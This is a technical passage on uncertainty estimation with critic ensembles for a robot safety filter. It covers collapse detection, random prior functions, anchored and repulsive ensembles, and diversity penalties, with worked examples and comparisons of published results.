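To detect collapse, a builder needs sets of states that stay the same throughout training. The walking robot could use three:

- ordinary steps on the flat floor, recorded but kept out of training
- steps shortly before a fall, also kept out of training, whose outcome hardly depends on the policy that acts next
- unfamiliar steps, such as normal joint readings combined with photographs of ledges and stairs

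Every 10,000 updates or so, the program should log each member's predictions on all three sets, and their mean and spread. It should also log the error on the first two sets, where the outcomes are known, and count the costly transitions left in the buffer. The unfamiliar steps need no labels, because the spread does not depend on the true cost. CKA is optional, but it can help explain a fall in the spread if the builder uses the unbiased version or several thousand states.

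Suppose early in training the spread is 0.08 on ordinary steps and 0.20 on unfamiliar ones. The table shows how to read some later logs.

| Later log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 on ordinary steps, 0.18 on unfamiliar ones, errors falling | Legitimate learning |
| 0.01 on both, with no new data about ledges or stairs | Collapse |
| 0.01 on both, after such data entered the buffer | Probably legitimate learning |
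| Spread falls on steps before a fall while the error there rises | Members are forgetting the same hazard |
| Spread rises on every set just after a reset | One member is still retraining |

The second pattern may also be harmless, because the critics might have learned a general rule that correctly covers ledges. The builder can't tell from the spread alone, so they need to test the critics on withheld states, which are unfamiliar to the critics but have known outcomes. The builder also can't use the log to detect an ensemble that agreed about ledges from the start, because its spread was already too low to fall noticeably.

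If the log shows collapse, the builder can return to a version saved before the spread shrank and continue training with less weight decay, separate batches and a buffer that permanently keeps some of the recorded falls.

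## Adding random prior functions or anchors

Returning to a saved version helps only if the members once disagreed about ledges. If they agreed from the start, the builder needs another source of disagreement. Osband and colleagues create it by adding a different fixed random function to each member's output. Anchored ensembles instead pull each member's weights towards a different random point.

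### Training a critic around a fixed random function

Each member has two networks. Training adjusts the first one, $f_i$, in the usual way. The second one, the prior function $p_i$, keeps its random initial weights for good. The member's prediction is the sum

$$Q_i(s,a)=f_i(s,a)+b\,p_i(s,a)$$

The prior scale *b* controls how much the random function contributes. If the builder rescales the prior functions so that their outputs have a standard deviation of 1 across random draws, *b* is in the same units as the predicted cost.

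The algorithm repeats these steps for every member:

1. Give $f_i$ ordinary random initial weights.
2. Make a separate version of the data, by resampling the transitions or adding noise to the labels.
3. Draw random weights for $p_i$ and freeze them.
4. Adjust the weights of $f_i$ until the sum $f_i+b\,p_i$ fits the data.
5. Keep the sum, not $f_i$ alone, as the finished critic.

In temporal-difference learning, the sum also has to appear in the target. Each member uses a separate target, which carries its disagreement back to earlier states. For a cost critic, with $\bar f_i$ as the slowly updated copy, the target is

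$$y_i=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\bigl[\bar f_i(s',a')+b\,p_i(s',a')\bigr]$$

Leaving the prior out of the target would be a serious mistake. Suppose the robot walks steadily across a flat floor where every cost is zero, with each step so similar to the next that $f_i$ and $p_i$ hardly change. With the correct target, $f_i+b\,p_i$ must equal 0.9 times itself, so it settles at zero. Without the prior in the target, $f_i+b\,p_i$ must equal $0.9f_i$, so $f_i$ settles at $-10\,b\,p_i$ and the prediction at $-9\,b\,p_i$. With *b* = 0.5, the critics would have a spread of 4.5 even on the most familiar floor.

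The members agree on recorded steps because each $f_i$ learns to cancel its own prior there. Suppose the label for a floor step is 0. If two members' scaled priors output 0.30 and −0.20, their $f_i$ learn to output −0.30 and 0.20, so both members predict 0. But $f_i$ is never trained at the ledge, so it can cancel its prior there only to the extent that the ledge resembles the floor.

### How large the prior has to be

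Suppose every recorded cost is zero, the case in which resampling creates no disagreement. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that the data contain a single step, $x_0$, and the robot now proposes an unseen step, *x*. Let *r* be their similarity, meaning the correlation between a prior's outputs at the two steps across random draws. If $f_i$ starts near zero, fits the recorded step exactly and extrapolates in the same proportion *r*, the member's prediction and the spread of a large ensemble are

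$$Q_i(x)=b\,\bigl[p_i(x)-r\,p_i(x_0)\bigr],\qquad \sigma=b\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The mean prediction is zero, so with *k* = 1 the upper bound equals the spread.

| Similarity to the recorded step | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the filter passes a ledge with a similarity of 0.2 when *b* = 0.1 but blocks it when *b* = 0.5. If the ledge has a similarity of 0.95, as in the earlier wide-network example, the filter passes it even at *b* = 0.5. Raising *b* to 1.3 would block that ledge, but it would also give a harmless step with a similarity of 0.98 an upper bound of 0.26, leaving much less room below the threshold for any real risk.

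If the trained network extrapolates in some other proportion, $a$, the squared spread is $b^2[(1-r^2)+(a-r)^2]$, so a mismatch between $a$ and $r$ can only increase the spread. More recorded steps usually reduce the spread, because $f_i$ learns the prior's outputs at more points.

With few members, the result also depends on chance, because the members' mean and measured spread both vary. If the priors' outputs are normally distributed, an ensemble with *b* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2 would have an upper bound above 0.4 at only about half of such ledges with five members, and at about 70% with twenty. The maximum rule would block 69% with five members and 99% with twenty.

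Nobody knows the value of *r* for a ledge, but a builder can estimate the effect of *b* before training the real critics. One way is to set *b* = 1, train each $f_i$ on labels of zero on every recorded step, and measure the spread on ordinary steps kept out of training and on photographs of ledges. If the spread is 0.05 on the ordinary steps and 0.31 at the ledges, *b* = 1.3 would give roughly 0.07 and 0.40. This works only for hazards the builder thought to photograph.

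### Priors and bounded outputs

Many critics end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the builder adds the prior before the sigmoid, training on zero costs can make the prior almost irrelevant. This training pushes the sigmoid's input far below zero, perhaps to −4 at a ledge that looks like a floor. A spread of 0.5 around −4 in the input shrinks to about 0.009 in the output.

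If the prior is added after the sigmoid, $f_i$ can't be negative, so it can't cancel a positive prior. For example, a member whose scaled prior outputs 0.30 on the flat floor can never predict less than 0.30 there.

A simple solution is to leave the sum unbounded during training and clip each prediction to the range from 0 to 1 only when the filter uses it. With *b* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, clipping changes the mean of a large ensemble from 0 to 0.19 and the spread from 0.49 to 0.27. The upper bound is 0.46, nearly the same as before clipping.

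### Exact only for linear regression

Osband and colleagues justify their method through Bayesian regression. This starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the model's weights, and uses the data to turn it into an updated distribution, the posterior. Suppose the model is linear, each weight has prior variance λ, and the labels contain normally distributed noise with a known variance τ². For each member, draw prior weights $\tilde\theta_i$ and add fresh noise to every label $y_n$ to get $\tilde y_n$. Then calculate

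$$\tilde\theta_i+\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_n\bigl(\tilde y_n-x_n\cdot(\tilde\theta_i+\theta)\bigr)^2+\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

Here θ corresponds to $f_i$ and $\tilde\theta_i$ to the prior function. Osband and colleagues prove that each result is an exact sample from the posterior, so the spread of a large ensemble equals the correct Bayesian uncertainty.

In a model with one weight, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25, and a single input of 1 with label 0, Bayes' rule gives a posterior variance of 0.2. Each ensemble member's trained weight is 0.8 times its noisy label plus 0.2 times its prior draw, so the variance across members is 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.2, which matches the posterior. Without the label noise, it would be only 0.04. The prior draws supply the uncertainty where data are missing, but the members also need label noise or resampling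 to capture the uncertainty that comes from having few or noisy data.

The proof does not cover neural networks, whose outputs are not linear in their weights. It also does not cover temporal-difference learning, where the labels contain the members' own predictions. Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check on the method.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary ensembles of very wide networks do not give the Bayesian answer either. An ensemble gives a Bayesian posterior only if the neural tangent kernel matches the kernel that describes how strongly the initial outputs at two inputs vary together. In the one-step example, this condition is *a* = *r*.

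They also construct a random function that makes the kernels match, following earlier work on ensembles by He and colleagues. In a regression test with ten training points, the theory's predictions became more accurate as the networks became wider. It is unclear how well the theory carries over to ordinary networks, which learn features, or to data that change while a robot learns.

### Pulling each member towards its own anchor

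An anchored ensemble needs no second network. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, draw a random set of weights, the anchor $w_i^0$, for each member before training. For *M* labels, member *i* then minimises

$$L_i=\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}\bigl(y_n-Q_i(x_n)\bigr)^2+\frac1M\sum_j\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_j}\bigl(w_{ij}-w_{ij}^0\bigr)^2$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the prior variance of weight *j*. The pull is stronger when the labels are noisier or the prior is narrower. As the amount of data grows, the pull becomes weaker relative to the errors on the data.

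Ordinary weight decay uses the same formula with every anchor at zero. As the previous section described, it gradually erases the differences between members in the parts of the weights that affect only unseen states. The anchored loss pulls those parts towards a different random value in each member, so the differences last however long training continues.

Pearce and colleagues derive the Bayesian justification by assuming that the prior and the likelihood are both normal in the weights. They prove that anchors drawn from a sufficiently wide distribution give exactly the right posterior. In the one-weight example, the anchors would need a variance of 5, although the prior variance is 1. Calculating the required variance means knowing how tightly the data constrain the weights, which is impractical for a network.

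So the practical method draws the anchors from the prior. The ensemble's mean still matches the posterior mean, but its variance is generally too small. In the one-weight example the variance is 0.04, the same as for a prior function without label noise, when it should be 0.2. The method also tends to overestimate how strongly weights depend on each other, which Pearce and colleagues prove for models with two weights.

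The approximation is exact for "extrapolation parameters", which have no effect on the fit to the training data but may affect new predictions. Suppose a critic has a hidden unit that becomes active only when the ground drops away. No recorded step activates it, so the data don't constrain the weight that connects it to the output. Each member keeps its own anchor value for that weight, which is the correct Bayesian result. The spread is therefore too small mainly where there are data and closer to correct where there are none, which is a relatively acceptable error for a safety filter.

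In tests on regression, images, text and reinforcement learning, anchored ensembles had an advantage over standard ones. *Which Model to Trust* (2021), a comparison of learned models for continuous control, used anchored ensembles partly because they were expected to give well-calibrated uncertainty. The evidence from reinforcement learning with deep critics is less encouraging.

### Chain tasks, cartpole and Montezuma's Revenge

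Osband and colleagues used exploration tasks, where the agent has to find a rare reward, to compare ways of adding a prior. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one ensemble member at random and follows the actions that member rates highest. A member that happens to predict a high reward in an unfamiliar place will lead the agent there.

In the chain task, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with *N* rows and *N* columns and drops one row per step. At each step it can move left with no penalty or right with a penalty of 0.01/*N*. Only an agent that moves right at every step earns the reward of 1, for a total of 0.99. Every other policy earns zero or less. The action that moves the agent right differs from square to square. An agent that acts at random would need about $2^N$ episodes to find the reward, or roughly a million for *N* = 20.

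The comparison tested ensembles of 20 small networks on grids with up to 60 rows, using five random seeds. In all three versions, each transition had a 50% chance of entering each member's data.

| Source of prior | Result |
|---|---|
| None beyond the initial weights | Better than random exploration, but failed on large grids |
| Pull towards the initial weights | Little or no better than no prior |
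| Added prior function | Solved large grids, with learning time growing roughly as *N*³ |

The pull towards initial weights is close to an anchored loss, so the result is a reason for caution about anchors. In a linear model, pulling the weights towards a random point is equivalent to adding a random function. Osband and colleagues suspect that the two differ in deep networks because penalizing a huge number of weights does little to control the output. But the result comes from a test of one small architecture on an artificial task, and the anchors were the weights from which training started.

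Larger ensembles solved larger grids, though the benefit levelled off fairly early. The chosen prior scale of 10 isn't comparable with *b* in the table above, because it multiplied the raw output of a small random network, while *b* applies to priors with a standard deviation of 1.

In the cartpole task, a pole attached to a cart starts out hanging down. The agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and the cart is nearly still at the centre, and each movement reduces its reward by 0.1. The ensemble with added priors earned a positive total, while the same ensemble without priors, an agent with random exploration and a strong continuous-control method never did. When the prior scale was too small, the agent learned to stay still and earned nothing. When it was large, learning took longer.

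Montezuma's Revenge is a video game in which hundreds of moves can separate one reward from the next. The ensemble learned from the screen image, and its members shared image layers to save computation. Averaged over three seeds, the results depended strongly on the prior scale, and adding the prior made a clear difference to whether exploration succeeded.

These experiments show that a random function can keep critics' predictions different for long enough to affect decisions, but they don't test whether this disagreement detects danger. If a prior makes an exploring agent wrongly expect a reward, the agent visits that state, observes the actual reward and retrains. A safety filter can't correct itself this way, because when its prior wrongly predicts a fall, it blocks the step and the robot never collects the data that would correct the prediction. A prior that is too large therefore slows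 exploration, but it could make a filter block a harmless action permanently.

### Designing the random functions

A standard random network can be a poor prior even at the right scale. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained ensembles of ten on a one-dimensional regression task with separate clusters of data. Ordinary two-layer random networks were almost linear over the whole range. If $f_i$ matches a nearly straight line in two clusters, it also matches the line in the gap between them, so the ensemble's spread disappeared in the gap, as it did without any prior.

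They replaced these networks with sums of random cosine waves. The waves' frequencies determine how quickly similarity falls with distance *d* between two inputs:

$$r=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale ℓ is the builder's choice. With these priors, the spread remained in the gaps and grew with distance from the data.

A shorter length scale ℓ can help more than a larger *b*. Suppose the floor and the ledge have a similarity of 0.95. Dividing ℓ by four lowers the similarity to $0.95^{16}$ = 0.44, which raises the minimum spread from 0.16 to 0.45 when *b* = 0.5. But harmless steps also become less similar to one another, so the robot needs more recorded floor steps to avoid false alarms. The formula also assumes that distance between inputs is meaningful. This is rarely true of raw camera images, where a shadow can change more pixels than a ledge does.

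Random draws can also turn out alike by chance, especially in a small ensemble. To prevent this, Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train the priors to differ before the agent collects any data. Their method picks random states and adjusts one prior at a time, using three terms:

- a reward for preferring different actions from the ensemble's median, up to a limit
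- a reward for curvature, which keeps the functions from being nearly linear
- a penalty on large outputs

The priors then stay fixed. In an example with ten members, the random priors were nearly straight lines, and most crossed zero at the same place. The first term pushed the lines far apart but left them straight, and the curvature term made them bend. Weng and Li report faster learning than with random priors on a chain task and three classic control problems. The tests used five seeds and again measured exploration.

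Their first term would need to change for a safety critic, because it compares preferences between actions rather than predictions. If one prior is 0.4 higher than another for every action in a state, both imply the same preferences, so the term treats them as identical. At a threshold of 0.4, that difference could decide whether the filter blocks every action or none.

### One network that estimates the spread

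Priors increase the resources an ensemble needs. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) notes that the method has to maintain a prior network beside each trained one. Five members therefore need ten networks, which doubles the number of parameters if the prior and trained networks are the same size, although the priors need no training.

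*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, the work by Zanger and colleagues that derived the temporal-difference formula for wide networks, replaces the ensemble with one trained network, *u*, and one fixed random network, *g*. The random network supplies an artificial reward for each recorded transition:

$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a')$$

By construction, *g* is the exact value function for this reward. Temporal-difference learning trains *u* on the same reward. If the data cover everything the policy will do later, *u* can recover *g*. Otherwise an error remains, and its square measures the uncertainty.

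In the three-state chain from the discussion of targets, suppose *g* outputs 0.50, 0.20 and −0.30 at $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The artificial rewards for the two recorded steps are 0.50 − 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.32 and 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.47. No transition starts at $s_3$, where *u* happens to output 0.10, an error of 0.40. Training then gives *u* a value of 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.56 at $s_2$ and 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.82 at $s_1$. The errors there are 0.36 and 0.32, so the error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, as the spread does with separate targets.

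For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble with separate targets. A single draw of *g* gives a noisy estimate, so they give the networks several output heads. The estimate from *M* heads is as good as one from *M* + 1 ensemble members.

Their experiment resembles a safety decision. An agent in a small grid world has to open a door of a given colour. It learns from recordings of a policy that is expert in most situations but always fails in some, such as when the door is on the north wall. Before starting, the agent can reject some tasks, and must then attempt one of the rest. The table shows the average return for the smallest and largest grids.

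| How the agent chooses which tasks to reject | Maximum size 5 | Maximum size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Novelty of the first step | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 with priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 with priors | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 with priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Single network with artificial rewards | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The single network did about as well as 35 members, with differences within the reported uncertainty. The novelty measure uses the error of a network trained to copy *g* by ordinary regression. This error disappears at every recorded step, even if the data for later steps are missing. The novelty measure did worse than random rejection, although a version with an added prior mechanism reached 10.41 and 5.64. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that such regression errors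 shrink too quickly, and proposes learning value functions for random rewards instead.

Using a single network could therefore greatly reduce the computation needed for the upper bound. The builder would still need an ordinary safety critic for the mean prediction, and the artificial reward after a fall would have to be *g*(*s*, *a*) alone, to match the critic's target. The network's estimate would also miss whatever the ensemble's spread misses, because neither the artificial rewards nor the errors depend on the costs of recorded steps that did not end in a fall.

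The proof also treats the heads as independent even though they share their hidden layers. That is correct for infinitely wide networks, which don't learn features, but the earlier concern about shared trunks still applies to real networks. In the door experiment, wider networks did better, and the ensembles improved with width in much the same way.

### Hazards that a random prior misses

A prior can respond only to differences in its input. If it receives joint angles and speed but no camera image, an ordinary floor step and a step over the ledge give it the same input. Their similarity is 1, so the spread is zero for any *b*.

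A prior that takes its input from a shared trunk has almost the same problem. With the nearly identical floor and ledge features from the earlier example, a linear prior has a similarity above 0.999, and the spread with *b* = 0.5 is only 0.008. Giving the prior the raw image instead only partly solves this. If the trunk discards details of the image that affect the prior, the trained heads can't cancel the prior even on recorded floors, and the filter raises false alarms there.

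A prior also doesn't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar things from harmless ones. If a patterned carpet and a ledge both have a similarity of 0.2 to the recorded floor, both get a spread of 0.49 with *b* = 0.5. Suppose all members share the same errors across unseen states, with a variance of 1. Adding this prior lowers the error correlation from 1 to 0.81, but only by raising each member's error variance to 1.24, so no member becomes more accurate.

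A prior with a positive average can be more useful, because the critics then predict some danger wherever they have no data. In the linear model, the Bayesian equivalence holds for any average. If every prior has an average of 0.5 after scaling and the data contain one harmless step, the mean prediction at an unseen step is 0.5 × (1 − *r*), which is 0.40 at a similarity of 0.2 and 0.03 at 0.95. Osband and colleagues mention that priors could include knowledge of the task but leave this to future work.

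Places where the spread happens to be low are harder to deal with. Even with *k* = 2, five members with *b* = 0.5 would allow about one in eight unseen steps at a similarity of 0.2, because their random functions happen to give low values there. If the policy proposes ten such steps and the priors vary independently between them, there is about a 74% chance that at least one passes. Searching for an acceptable action therefore leads the robot to unseen steps that the ensemble fails to flag.

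*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) describes a similar problem for policies that learn under an uncertainty penalty. If the uncertainty estimate for an action is too low by chance, a larger penalty makes that action more attractive relative to the others. The paper's method instead keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour wherever uncertainty is high. With the same uncertainty estimates, from an ensemble with random priors, this method did consistently better than the penalty on two simple control tasks and Atari games. Similarly, the walking robot would return to a recorded gait when its first proposal fails the check, instead of searching through more unfamiliar steps.

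## Adding a penalty that pushes members apart

Random priors make members differ by chance, so two draws can be nearly the same. Repulsion more directly encourages differences by adding a term to the training update that measures how alike the members currently are and pushes similar ones apart.

### One step of repulsion

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all *N* members together. At each step, member *i* changes its weights $w_i$ as follows:

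$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\eta\left[\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid \mathcal D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}\kappa(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j\kappa(w_i,w_j)}\right],\qquad \kappa(w_i,w_j)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

Here η is the step size and $p(w_i\mid\mathcal D)$ is the posterior probability of the weights given the data. The first term in the brackets is ordinary training, which moves the weights towards a better fit. The second is the repulsion. The kernel κ measures how similar two members are, from 1 for identical weights to almost 0 for distant ones, and the width *h* determines how quickly it falls with distance. The kernel's gradient points towards the other member, so the minus sign moves the two apart.

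Suppose two members have one weight each, the best fit is at 0, and the training gradient is −*w*. With *h* = 1, weights of 0.2 and 0.4 have a kernel score of 0.961. With a step size of 0.1, one update gives:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Training gradient | −0.200 | −0.400 |
| Repulsion | −0.196 | +0.196 |
| New weight | 0.160 | 0.380 |

The gap grows from 0.20 to 0.22, whereas training alone would have shrunk it to 0.18. After many steps the members settle at about −0.52 and 0.52, where the penalty's push apart balances training's pull together.

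### When the result is Bayesian

D'Angelo and Fortuin prove that this update makes the members a sample from the true posterior, but only in the limit of infinitely many members. The kernel scores must also exactly estimate how densely the members are packed, which requires the kernel width to shrink towards zero as the number of members grows.

Two members are far from that limit. In the example, the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 1, but the members' spread is 0.52. Changing the width *h* can't fix this, because the spread is 0.30 at *h* = 0.1 and never exceeds 0.53. From *h* = 2 upwards, the members merge because the repulsion is always weaker than the pull of the data. In practice, D'Angelo and Fortuin recalculate the width during training from the median distance between members, which worked better than any fixed value they tried.

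The proof also assumes fixed labels, so the guarantee does not cover a safety critic, whose targets change during training.

### What the kernel can compare

The kernel can compare things other than weights, and the choice determines what kind of difference the repulsion creates.

| What the kernel compares | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Needs no input states | Different weights can give the same predictions |
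| Outputs | Acts directly on the spread | Acts only around the chosen states |
| Features | Encourages members to use different information | Different features can still lead to the same output |
| Input gradients | Lets members agree on recorded states | Makes training about three times as slow |
| Outputs of last layers on a shared trunk | Adds little computation | Cannot restore information the trunk has lost |

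Weight repulsion can push critics' weights apart without changing any prediction. Reordering a critic's hidden units, as in the earlier example of tilt and grip, changes the weights but not the function. Rescaling can do the same. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving those out of it leaves the critic's output unchanged. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) applied weight repulsion to ten output heads on a shared network and got results identical to those without repulsion.

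Output repulsion compares the members' predictions on a batch of states, and it affects other states only as far as the networks generalise. Suppose it produces a spread of 0.50 on photographs of stairs. If any change in a critic's output there causes half as large a change at the ledge, the spread at the ledge is about 0.25. If it causes a change only 2% as large on a wet floor, the spread there rises by 0.01.

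Input gradients describe how a prediction changes as the input changes. *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) pushes the members' input gradients apart at the training points. Two critics can both predict 0.05 for a floor step while one predicts more risk as the ground drops and the other predicts less. They fit the label for that step equally well but disagree on inputs away from it.

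Trinh and colleagues compare only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths. When every recorded cost is zero, the critics can become almost flat. If each gradient has a length of 0.01, moving one unit away from the data makes two critics differ by at most 0.02, even if their gradients point in opposite directions.

### Small gains on images

D'Angelo and Fortuin first tested repulsion with 50-member ensembles on a one-dimensional regression whose data formed two separate clusters. The plain ensemble and weight repulsion both gave too little uncertainty between the clusters, while output repulsion closely matched an accurate but computationally intensive Bayesian method.

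The results on images were less clear. One test trained 50 networks on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data. Another trained 20 networks on colour photographs of animals and vehicles and used house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for detecting unfamiliar data with the version of the update shown above.

| Measure | No repulsion | Weights | Outputs |
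|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing: accuracy | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| Clothing: detection by disagreement | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| Photographs: accuracy | 85.6% | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| Photographs: detection by disagreement | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| Photographs: detection by entropy | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.791 |

Output repulsion made disagreement a slightly better signal in both tests, with gains of 0.005 and 0.022. On photographs, it also lowered accuracy and made entropy, which measures how undecided the average prediction is, a clearly worse signal. The plain ensemble's entropy was the best detector of all, but a critic that predicts a single cost has no equivalent of it, so the disagreement scores are more relevant to a safety filter.

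Trinh and colleagues concluded from earlier work that neither weight nor output repulsion had significantly improved on plain ensembles. Their own comparison supports this. They trained ensembles of ten members on photographs in 100 classes, and also tested them on photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Repulsion between | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
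| Nothing | 81.8% | 54.3% |
| Weights | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Outputs | 80.1% | 51.9% |
| Features | 82.1% | 54.8% |
| Input gradients, equal in all directions | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| Input gradients, scaled to the data | 81.4% | 56.1% |

The scaled version repels more strongly along the directions in which the training images vary most. It improved accuracy on corrupted images by 1.8 percentage points but reduced it by 0.4 points on clean ones. A compromise between the two gradient versions reached 82.1% on clean images and 55.3% on corrupted ones. In separate tests with features from a pretrained network, the members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than members of competing ensembles did. These gains are useful, but corrupted images still show familiar kinds of objects, so the accuracy scores don't measure whether the members would disagree about something entirely new.

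### Which unseen states to use

Output repulsion may have done badly because earlier methods applied it to the training data. Every recorded state has a target, so pushing the members apart on those states makes at least some of them wrong and causes underfitting.

Steger and colleagues tested this explanation with ten linear heads on a frozen network. The training images included clear digits and ambiguous ones that could belong to two classes. They then checked whether the heads' disagreement could distinguish ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images, such as clothing or foreign characters. A safety critic similarly has to distinguish a loose tile, where falls are partly due to chance, from a ledge, for which it has no data.

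| Where the repulsion acted | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.962 |
| Training images | 0.954 |
| Training images cut into patches and shuffled | 0.977 to 0.991 |
| Another set of handwritten characters | 0.995 |

The difference between the first two rows is smaller than the variation between runs, but the gain in the last row is not. The test images came from different datasets than the images used for repulsion, so the disagreement generalised to some extent. Five separate networks without repulsion scored 0.939. A method that uses no ensemble and instead measures how dense the training data are around a feature vector scored almost 1.

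For a safety critic, the choice of states probably matters more than the choice of kernel. The builder of the walking robot could generate them in several ways:

- **Adding noise to recorded inputs.** This is cheap and creates disagreement at the edge of the data, but a noisy picture of a floor does not resemble a ledge.
- **Shuffling or replacing camera images.** Normal joint readings combined with photographs of stairs, water or ledges cover more hazards, though only kinds that the builder has thought of.
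- **Changing a simulator.** Different friction, weight or terrain gives states that are physically consistent.
- **Trying new actions in recorded states.** This covers unusual movements but not unusual places.

In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) train reward critics on transitions from a normal simulator and apply repulsion on transitions from one with altered physics. They then measure the critics' variance on a small dataset from the real robot. If the variance is above a threshold, they add the altered transitions to the ordinary training data, alter the simulator further and train again. Once the variance is low enough, they deploy the policy. They report reliable detection of unfamiliar conditions in simulated locomotion and on a four-legged robot.

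Their repulsion term does not compare the critics with one another. It penalises each critic for matching its own target $y_i$ on the altered transitions:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i(s,a)-y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

With δ = 0.1, the penalty is 1 if the critic matches its target and about 0.01 if it is 0.3 away. Five critics could therefore all reduce their penalty by making the same prediction, 0.3 above the target. Whether they move in different directions depends on their initial weights and the rest of training. A term that compares pairs of critics avoids this problem.

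With either kind of term, the critics still need separate targets to carry the disagreement back to earlier states.

Repulsion is most useful where the builder doesn't know the outcome. If the builder has photographs of ledges and knows that stepping over them ends in a fall, giving those steps a target of 1 is simpler, and all five critics then learn the correct answer instead of learning to disagree.

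### Diversity penalties for reward critics

Sheikh and Bölöni tried five penalties to prevent the collapse they had observed in Catcher, four of them based on measures of economic inequality. They treated the length of each network's weight vector as its income, and they rewarded inequality between the networks. For example, two networks with weight vectors of length 10 and 14 have a Gini coefficient of 4 / (2 × 24) = 0.083, which training is meant to increase.

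The penalties improved returns in all three games tested. The best versions at least doubled the return in a helicopter game and raised it by at least 50% in another. With five seeds per setting, most improvements were statistically significant.

It is less clear that diversity caused the gains. The length of a weight vector is a poor guide to what a network predicts, because rescaling can change the length without changing the function. Similarity between the two networks' outputs fell only from over 96% to about 90%. Sheikh and Bölöni consider this enough to prevent collapse, but they measured returns, not whether disagreement identified errors.

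In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) first trained reward critics on fixed datasets with a shared minimum target. Adding more critics worked surprisingly well, but on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, they needed 500 critics for stable learning.

Part of the benefit of a larger ensemble comes from the wider gap between the mean and minimum predictions. For independent, normally distributed predictions, this gap averages 1.54 standard deviations with 10 critics and 3.04 with 500, so doubling the spread of 10 critics' predictions would add about as much caution as training another 490 critics.

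An and colleagues found that policies did worse when the critics' action gradients were aligned. An action gradient $\nabla_aQ_i$ measures how a critic's prediction changes as the action changes. If all critics agree on a recorded step and predict the same increase for a slightly longer stride, they also agree on the longer stride, although no data support it.

They make this precise for gradients of length 1. Let 1 − ε be the smallest cosine between any two critics' gradients, and let *D* be the number of action dimensions. If the critics agree at the recorded action and are linear around it, there is a direction in which moving the action by a distance *d* gives a variance of at most

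$$\frac{1}{D}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,d^2\varepsilon$$

For ten critics, two action dimensions and a distance of 0.5, the spread in that direction is at most 0.05 when the smallest cosine is 0.98, and at most 0.34 when the gradients are perpendicular.

Their method, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a penalty on the squared length of the average normalised gradient. Up to constants, this is the average cosine between pairs of critics:

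$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\nabla_aQ_i\cdot\nabla_aQ_j}{\lVert\nabla_aQ_i\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_aQ_j\rVert}$$

EDAC needed as little as a tenth of the critics and achieved the best results at the time on most of the benchmark tasks. This is the strongest evidence that a diversity penalty can replace additional members, though it concerns critics that estimate reward, not safety. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (Zheng, 2025) added the same penalty to a newer algorithm and reported faster and more stable learning in simulated locomotion. It also added an ensemble, so the result does not isolate the penalty's effect. *UACER* (2025) uses a diversified ensemble to stabilise training when an adversary disturbs the agent.

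The average cosine can be low even when the critics agree in an important direction. Suppose half the critics predict more risk for longer strides and the other half predict less, but none predicts any change with sideways movement. The average gradient is zero, so the penalty is as low as it can be, yet all the critics still agree about an untried sideways step. An and colleagues would have preferred to maximise disagreement in the direction where it is smallest, but they judged that this would take too much computation.

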